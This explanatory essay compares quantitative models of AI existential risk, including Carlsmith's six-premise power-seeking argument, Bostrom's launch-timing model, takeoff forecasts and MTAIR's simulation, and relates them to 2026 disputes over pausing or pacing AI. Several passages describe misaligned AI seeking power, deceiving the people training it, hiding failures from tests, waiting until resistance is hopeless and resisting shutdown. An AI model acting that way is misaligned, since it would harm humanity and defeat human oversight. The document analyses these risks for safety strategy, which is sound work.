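# How quantitative models of AI existential risk shape strategy disputes among AI safety organizations

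## What are these models, and what do the organizations disagree about?

Quantitative models of AI existential risk estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and how much a given policy would change that chance. Philosophers, economists and forecasters build them. Some are a page of multiplication, while others are simulations with dozens of adjustable inputs. AI safety organizations and their funders use the results to argue about whether money and political effort should go into safety research, slowing AI development, or laws and treaties.

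One such argument began in late 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged AI companies to improve their most capable ("frontier") models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November and added an outline for legislation, but still opposed a pause in AI development. Amodei argues that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe AI is possible.

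The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The group welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but rejected its central assumption. It thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and that the United States does not lead China by that much. It therefore considers an international deal probably necessary and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

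The two sides are closer on some of the facts than this suggests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from Amodei's second essay in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland would probably accept that. They disagree about how long the safety work takes. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligent system safe. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the lead, though his plan includes export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China. A quantitative model can take both the length of the lead and the time needed for safety work as inputs.

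### The vocabulary of risk and value

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens given that another does. In an invented example, there is a 40% chance that some company deploys a powerful misaligned system this century. The chance of takeover is lower, at 10%, because many misaligned systems would never attempt it or would fail. If takeover can only come from a misaligned system, its probability given that a company has deployed one is 10 divided by 40, or 25%.

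Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If nine in ten takeovers would end that way, takeover contributes 9 percentage points. Suppose other AI-caused disasters, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help, add 3 more. The existential risk from AI is then 12%. A person's own probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom), and someone who believed all of these numbers would report that total as theirs.

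People who quote a p(doom) often have different events in mind, so their figures can't be meaningfully averaged. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei gave 10–25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which a civilization might survive. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI that outperforms humans at all tasks is developed.

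Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an unusually stark example. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or cure aging and raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. Building it lengthens expected life if

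(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At even odds of annihilation the expected remaining life is still 700 years.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, pointing out that nuclear plant regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The same 10% is easily acceptable under Bostrom's inequality, so the disagreement here isn't about the probability. Bostrom's calculation uses the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, rather than the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so including them can make the expected loss from even a small risk very large. The two positions also compare different options. Bostrom's test compares launching now with never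 launching, whereas MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

Finally, marginal value is how much one more unit of money or effort would reduce the risk. If another $10 million of safety research would lower the risk from 12% to 11.9%, its marginal value is 0.1 percentage points. A funder comparing grants needs that figure much more than the 12%. Someone could have a p(doom) of 90% and still think the marginal value of every available project is close to zero.

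### Four kinds of model

A risk decomposition splits one probability into steps or scenarios and estimates each separately. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. The first is that capable, planning AI systems become feasible by 2070, and the last is that humanity's loss of power to them would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it, then multiplies the six together. The result was about 5% when the report was published and above 10% a year later. Carlsmith deliberately leaves aside what anyone could do to lower the risk. To get a recommendation from a decomposition like this, a strategist also has to judge which premises a policy would make less likely, and by how much.

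Models of when to launch superintelligence include a policy judgment. Bostrom's model uses the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, the rate at which safety work lowers that probability, death rates before and after a successful launch, and any discount on later benefits. From these it calculates the highest risk worth accepting and the best length of delay. A model like this treats the launch as a single decision made by one actor, which Bostrom acknowledges is a simplification.

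Takeoff models describe how fast AI capabilities grow once AI speeds up AI research. The one that figures most in the 2026 dispute is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It uses the growth of computing power and research labor, the trend in how long a coding task AI systems can complete, and assumptions about "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It has three stages, in which AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without needing human researchers. The model outputs dates for milestones rather than a probability of catastrophe. One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can fully automate AI research and development.

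The group concedes that only some of the inputs rest on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses". METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the group's model, against 8 in the alternative that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, built for comparison. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown; before the update, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance before 2029. In strategy disputes, takeoff models are used to estimate how much a policy would delay AI progress, by comparing simulations with and without it. Lifland estimates that the delay from Amodei's proposals ranges from a few days to a few months.

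The remaining kind of model divides a limited resource among competing uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a company that must split its computing power ("compute") among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to paying customers. The inputs include how fast compute grows, how the monthly hazard (the chance of catastrophe in a month, given that none has happened yet) rises with capability, how much safety research lowers it, and caps on lost customer services and on delay. The model produces a schedule for the three shares and determines whether the next unit of safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

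Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan draws the paper's baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and says that the results depend on judgments about risk. The models are therefore not independent, and a mistake in one group's scenario can carry over into another author's optimal policy.

### The options under comparison

Technical safety research tries to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intended, and to detect systems that do not. In Gan's model, this research builds a stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard, so earlier work reduces more of them.

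A pause stops the development of more capable frontier AI, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, slows development without stopping it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing more broadly as any intervention that delays the arrival of AIs at a given capability level, which makes a pause its most extreme form. To pace development, Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of compute that goes to capability research and have independent auditors check the accounts.

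Governance covers laws, treaties and company commitments. Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve AI systems, and pacing. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, show that the law would set minimum requirements, leaving states mostly free to go further and companies still liable for harm. A treaty can be far more restrictive. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of several near-frontier models of 2025, and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

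These options overlap, which makes them harder to rank. A treaty is one way to enforce a pause, and a pause is more useful if researchers use the time well. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue intended aims. In the risk models' terms, the marginal value of a month of delay depends on what safety research can accomplish in that month.

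### Who recommends what

MIRI's technical governance team wants the United States and China to lead a global effort to halt progress toward superintelligence until the dangers are solved, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause now and then a negotiated slowdown. Its *AI 2040* lays out the group's preferred deal, Plan A, which would make AI research public and let many companies in many countries advance slowly together. In the published scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, a co-author, spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". If talks failed because the Chinese government was set on racing, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

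Anthropic's chief executive says the company favors pacing AI development rather than pausing it. The company has committed to embedded evaluators and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It asks governments to impose similar requirements on its competitors.

Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, appears in this dispute mainly through its staff. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, co-wrote *AI 2040*, which commits Greenblatt, but not Redwood, to Plan A. PauseAI, a campaign group, demands an international halt to training the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Coefficient Giving, the large funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, makes grants for both technical safety research and AI governance.

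Readers often mistake personal estimates for institutional positions. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, but the 5% was his own "highly-unstable, subjective estimate", not the funder's. Amodei's 10–25% is likewise his own estimate, not Anthropic's. A model's output can also differ from its builder's own forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave a median date in late 2030 using Eli Lifland's inputs, but Lifland set his personal forecast at mid-2032, mostly to allow for flaws in the model that he could not identify.

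MIRI's leaders, by contrast, argue for a much higher risk than its treaty proposal relies on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The treaty proposal cites the book but bases its case on a 10% risk, so a critic who persuaded a reader to lower their estimate from near-certainty to 10% would still need to answer the proposal's argument.

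## How do six conditional probabilities become one estimate of the risk?

All six premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained power over people, or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. The threshold is fairly low, since an APS system needn't match humans at everything, and some might not be very threatening.

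Such a system might seek power because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, an idea that writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith contrasts the danger with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup, as a capable system with the wrong objective might.

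Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. The system doesn't have to behave well in every conceivable situation, and developers could meet the standard partly by limiting what it can do or where they use it.

### The premises and the reasons for the numbers

Every premise has the same deadline, 2070. Anyone estimating the later probabilities has to assume that the earlier premises have already come true.

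The first premise, feasibility, is that it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gives this 65%, based on his own forecast and on research at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's model there, which compared AI training with the human brain, produced a probability above 65% for transformative AI by 2070. Surveys were less helpful. Depending on the wording, AI experts asked in 2017 gave a median probability above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but 3% or 10% for the "full automation of labor" by the same year.

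If APS systems are feasible, Carlsmith puts 80% on strong incentives to build them. Running a company or a research program seems to require planning and a broad understanding of the world, so developers will want machines with both. The cheapest training methods may also produce these properties whether or not anyone wants them. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables where the only affordable wood is flammable, which gives people an incentive to make flammable tables. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems do the work instead, without being APS systems individually or together. He is wary of arguing that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task, since such predictions have a poor record.

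The alignment premise is that building practically aligned APS systems is much harder than building ones that would seek power once deployed but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives it 40%. One reason for worry is that developers train on measurable stand-ins for what they want, so a system trained to win human approval could learn to deceive the people giving it. Another is that selecting for good results doesn't guarantee that a system will have those results as its goal. Carlsmith notes in the talk that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented condoms. On the other hand, training hard against visible power-seeking may remove much of it, and tests should catch many failures unless the system hides them. Developers who fear lawsuits or a public backlash also have reasons to hold back a doubtful system. Carlsmith adds that fifty years is a long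 time to make progress.

The next premise is that deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith puts this at 65% if the earlier premises hold. The threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far below one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States ($16 trillion). If attractive but misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones, he expects less responsible developers to use them and put pressure on the rest. But he also expects smaller accidents first, and the premise fails if governments and companies respond to those well enough.

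The disempowerment premise is that the damage grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Carlsmith gives it a 40% probability. Large failures could trigger product recalls, new laws or even global bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He doubts that these responses would always be enough. Misaligned systems might behave well until resistance was hopeless, and a rapid rise in capabilities would leave little time to learn from early failures. Safe methods might also cost enough to put developers who use them at a disadvantage.

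Finally, Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to such a loss of power being an existential catastrophe, though he admits he has not thought much about this estimate. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future by themselves. He sees little reason to expect intelligence alone to produce good aims. For example, a program built to lose at chess would not conclude that it should win just because it became smarter.

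### From six numbers to one

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six premises hold. The premises need not be independent, but each probability must be estimated as if the earlier premises were true. People tend to get this wrong. Someone who estimates the chance of disempowerment with today's world in mind, rather than a world that has just suffered a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI, will usually give too low a number.

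| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the total. Someone who puts the chance that alignment is the harder path at 80%, where Carlsmith put it at 40%, gets 10.3% instead of 5.1%. Changing disempowerment from 40% to 80% has the same effect. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point. Two people with different totals can compare their answers premise by premise to find where they disagree, which is one of the uses Carlsmith had in mind. Rohin Shah, an AI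 safety researcher, filled in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, then revised this to about 4% because he had probably set the trillion-dollar premise too low. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

Small disagreements can also compound. Raising each of the first five numbers by ten percentage points would make the overall estimate 12%, while lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. Few people could defend a subjective probability to within ten points, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to. His low and high inputs gave overall estimates of about 0.1% and 40%, and he reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

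As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, giving 65% to feasibility, 35% to the alignment comparison, and 20% to disempowerment amounting to an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. The alignment figure is lower than in the six-premise version because the shorter version doesn't first assume strong incentives, and developers without them would be less tempted by a doubtful system. The agreement isn't strong evidence for the total, since Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that breaking the question down this way may bias estimates downward.

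### Why the estimate doubled

Carlsmith's May 2022 note raised the total to above 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones had changed. In a 2023 essay, however, Carlsmith explains what had bothered him about his earlier numbers. He had put 65% on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems became feasible, so he was implicitly about 92% confident that humanity would be fine in that case. When he imagined facing a machine that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds implied.

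This is a consistency check, not new evidence about AI. Carlsmith found that the product of his probabilities conflicted with the reaction he expected to have, and he adjusted his estimate toward the reaction. He concedes that fear can mislead. For example, a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem likelier after boarding has no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. But Carlsmith trusts his future self in this case because that person will have seen far more of the technology. A reader who trusts the individual premises more than the expected reaction could reasonably stay at 5%.

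### What falls outside the product

The estimate leaves out several routes to catastrophe because each breaks one of the premises. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that fell short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases, so the 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Even that addition excludes scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, or in which misaligned systems ruin the future without seeking power.

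A strategist who wants to test a policy has to adjust the premises' probabilities by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict liability law would lower the chance of trillion-dollar harm from 65% to 52%. That is a cut of one fifth, so the total risk estimate would also fall by a fifth, from 5.1% to 4.1%. All the evidence for the law's effect has to come from outside the model.

A strategist also can't safely change one probability and leave the others alone. Better alignment research should make the alignment premise less likely. But if the premise still holds despite that research, the research has failed, and the situation may be unusually dangerous. If so, the later probabilities should go up, offsetting some of the reduction in estimated risk.

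The estimate is also hard to use for judging a pause, because it only covers catastrophes by 2070. If a treaty delayed APS systems from 2065 to 2075, the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 would fall to almost nothing, even if the world used the ten years badly and faced the same danger afterward. Judging a pause requires knowing how the probabilities of the later premises depend on the time available, which Carlsmith's estimates don't include.

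### Timing and deployment since 2021

The 65% for feasibility is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters and METR's simpler model both predict that AI research will be automated decades before Carlsmith's deadline. A system that could do all of that research would outperform the best humans at one of the power-granting tasks on his list, though it would also need to plan and to understand its strategic situation to count as an APS system.

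The incentives to build AI that plans and pursues goals also look much less doubtful. In 2021 Carlsmith could not tell whether a text generator like GPT-3 planned. In his 2023 essay he pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that had GPT-4 pursue goals on its own, and AI companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

If feasibility and incentives were both certain and the other four numbers stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%. But the other numbers should change too, so this isn't an updated estimate. Carlsmith counted the decades available for research as a reason for optimism about alignment. If APS systems arrive in the late 2020s, researchers won't have most of those decades, which is a reason to raise the alignment premise above 40%. However, researchers have also had real systems to study over the same four years, which could lower it.

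Deployment has become harder to define. Carlsmith wrote about decision-makers choosing to deploy a system that looks attractive. The waiting period in Amodei's second essay concerns a company using a model to build its successors, which can happen before any customer sees the model. Anyone who applies the six premises today has to decide whether such internal use counts as deployment. If it doesn't, a takeover that began inside a company's own research would be another route that the product of the six probabilities leaves out.

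### The MTAIR project's computer version

In 2023, members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) describes the model, which is an influence diagram, a chart in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. One part contains the six premises, another contains general reasons for trusting or distrusting arguments of this type, and a third combines the two into a final probability. On the front page, a user sets the six probabilities with sliders, and the program multiplies them.

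Users can also load answers from other people. Open Philanthropy had asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The median of the resulting totals was 9.15%, but the totals varied widely. A few reviewers did not give all the probabilities because they were reluctant to accept the breakdown into six premises. Martin and colleagues remark that one expert on AI risk may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be very unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

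The model therefore has a second layer of uncertainty. Carlsmith's probabilities express how likely each premise is to come true, and the model adds uncertainty about which probability to use. Instead of a single 40% for alignment, it uses a distribution of possible values, some much lower and some much higher, whose shape depends on how much the reviewers disagreed.

For each question, the model applies a bell curve to the logit of the probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a bell curve applied to the probability itself could produce values below 0% or above 100%. The logit can take any value. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, while 95% has about 2.9 and 5% about −2.9. The curve is centered on the logit of the reviewers' median answer, and its width matches the spread of their logits. The program picks a value from the curve and converts it back into a probability, which always lies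 between 0% and 100%. Statisticians call the resulting distribution logit-normal.

There is no simple formula for the product of six such distributions, so the program estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses a large number of random trials. In each trial, it draws one value at random for every premise and multiplies the six. One trial might draw 70%, 90%, 20%, 50%, 30% and 97%, which gives 1.8%. The next might draw 60%, 85%, 75%, 80%, 60% and 98%, which gives 18%. After thousands of trials, the program sorts the products. The value that a tenth of them exceed is its estimate of the level that the total has a 10% chance of exceeding. Because the draws are random, the curves wobble slightly, and running a hundred times as many trials reduces the wobble to about a tenth of its size.

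With the reviewers' spread as input, about 10% of the resulting distribution lies above a 17% chance of existential catastrophe and about 5% lies above 27%. Martin and colleagues describe these as shares of experts, but they come from a fitted curve, not a count of people. The difference matters at the lower end, where half of the simulated totals fall below 1% although the reviewers' own median was 9.15%. One likely reason is that the program draws the six values independently. A reviewer who is pessimistic about alignment is probably also pessimistic about disempowerment, but the simulation often combines one person's high answer with another's low one, and a single low factor makes the product small. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated and that their model ignores this.

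Martin and colleagues also ran the simulation around Carlsmith's original numbers, gradually widening the spread on all six. The median risk estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. The same thing happens in a simpler hypothetical case with two premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two 50% averages, but their median is only 9%. Martin and colleagues recommend the mean for someone who has to act on one probability, so wider uncertainty in this model is not a reason to think the world is safer.

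### Outside views and missing policies

The last part of the model weighs the six-premise calculation against an outside view, an estimate based on how similar claims have fared rather than on the details of this one. Martin and colleagues discuss five comparisons:

- what happens when a more capable species meets a less capable one
- the record of past predictions of extinction
- the odds that any given century is the most important in history
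- the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general
- the accuracy of forecasts about transformative technology

The comparison with species suggests a high risk, but most of the other comparisons suggest caution about dramatic claims. In particular, people often treat a warning of what will happen if nobody acts as a prediction that nobody will act.

The user converts these outside-view considerations into a probability and decides how much weight to give it. Suppose the six premises give 5% and the outside view gives 1%. In a simple weighted average, giving the premises three times the weight of the outside view produces 4%, and weighting the two equally produces 3%. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more weight than the default setting did. The choice of weights is as subjective as any of the premises, but users can see and change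 it.

Workshop participants also found problems with the premises. A takeover through legal business deals and quiet manipulation might never cause a trillion dollars of damage along the way. And even if aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, careful developers might have some and use them for defense. Anyone estimating the later premises must then average over worlds with and without such defenders, which makes it hard to give a single number. Several participants wanted to split the alignment premise into the questions of whether anyone builds misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

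Martin and colleagues hope that models like theirs will help people estimate the value of policies, but the one they describe has no input for a policy. A user can only guess how a pause or a research program would change the sliders and move them accordingly. As an example of a model that settled a dispute, they cite one about what to do with oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been at an impasse for decades. That model focused discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations involved ended up supporting the same plan. The AI model covers only the assumptions, so two organizations could agree on every slider and still disagree about whether to pause.

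## How far do structure and averaging move the estimate?

Two people can agree about every fact in Carlsmith's report and still reach different estimates, because they may assign probabilities to different events or combine the probabilities of people who disagree in different ways. Either choice can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires all of several conditions, so the risk is the product of their probabilities. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the modeler multiplies the chances of avoiding each danger and subtracts the result from 1. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's six premises as its conjunctive example and a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of MIRI as its disjunctive one. Soares describes several conditions, each of which could lead to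 catastrophe on its own.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about this forecast in 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction market prices implied 74%.

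Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three habits. People forget to estimate each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had happened, and they overlook routes that skip a stage. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. The markets' 74% required something like 90% on one remaining stage and 80% on the other, and Yudkowsky thinks those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market price.

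Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, cryonics would probably have become large and well funded, which would also make revival technology more likely. It is hard to adjust the probability of every later step for such an unlikely success.

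Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of only one serious route to revival. He conceded that imagining a surprise differs from experiencing one, but argued that two bad forecasts are weak evidence of how often the method fails. Businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who get through each stage of a purchase, which works better than guessing the overall rate. This is a fair defense of the method, though businesses have records for each stage, and no such records exist for AI takeovers.

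Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right answer if those probabilities are right. The fallacy concerns the probabilities people tend to supply, so the question for AI is whether Carlsmith's format leads people to give ones that are too low.

Lifland, reviewing Carlsmith's report, thought that it did. Asked how a catastrophe might happen, people picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and consider whether it would take over. Lifland would sooner reason like a board-game player who looks for a winning position. Here that means a state of the world in which no developer anywhere will release a system that disempowers humanity. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 95% chance of keeping its systems safe. If those chances are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Someone picturing a single developer would put the risk at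 5%, while someone picturing all ten would put it at 40%. (If all ten rely on the same safety method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the risk is closer to 5%.)

Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future depends on too many things his report doesn't cover, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. He agreed that the report could have said more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises gave a combined estimate of 30%, and he put the total risk from AI at 35–40%.

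*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021) uses the three-premise version of the argument and assigns the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's inputs to the same version were 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's total is 17 times Carlsmith's, and the structure can't explain the gap because both used the same one. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for feasibility, 2.7 times for alignment and nearly 5 times for disempowerment. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he had probably not corrected enough for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without satisfying all three premises. But no correction could raise 77% by more than a factor of 1.3, so most of this dispute is about AI rather than the structure of the argument.

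### Conditions for survival

Soares's 2022 essay reverses the model by treating catastrophe as the default unless several things go right. Middling answers then raise the risk estimate. Someone who has no idea and assigns 50% to each of six steps toward catastrophe gets a risk of 1.6%, but would get 98.4% by assigning 50% to each of six conditions for survival.

A model with more optimistic estimates for its individual parts can still produce a higher risk of doom. If humanity has four independent routes to survival, each with a 20% chance of working, and needs only one, the chance that all four fail is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, so the risk of doom is 41%. If survival instead requires four independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, so the risk of doom is 59%.

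Both calculations assume that the parts are independent. If the four parts always succeed or fail together, the ranking reverses:

| Structure | Doom if the parts are independent | Doom if they succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Four routes to survival at 20% each, any one enough | 41% | 80% |
| Four conditions for survival at 80% each, all needed | 59% | 20% |

Dependence between the parts raises the risk when humanity has backups, because whatever defeats one backup probably defeats the others, but lowers it when everything has to go right. Estimating each part conditional on the ones before it accounts for this in principle. People who estimate the parts separately miss it, and the table suggests that this mistake can matter more than the choice of structure.

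Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought that Carlsmith's model leans toward optimism because it gives humanity many ways to avoid catastrophe. They thought a model that requires many conditions for survival would lean toward pessimism, and they wanted analysts to give weight to both kinds of model.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive instead of how it might be destroyed. They describe four ways:

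- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals

They treat these as layers of protection and multiply the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They then calculate the risk for several imaginary people:

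| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates of each layer's chance of failing differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives every layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put this person's estimate of the risk at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 32%.

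This model is still conjunctive, since destruction requires all four layers to fail. But asking about survival shifts the burden of defending an estimate to the skeptic, who could doubt any one of Carlsmith's premises but here has to name a layer and explain why it would hold. Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt each layer. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, so progress may not stall. A ban would need worldwide agreement, while each country has reasons to keep going. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. And oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

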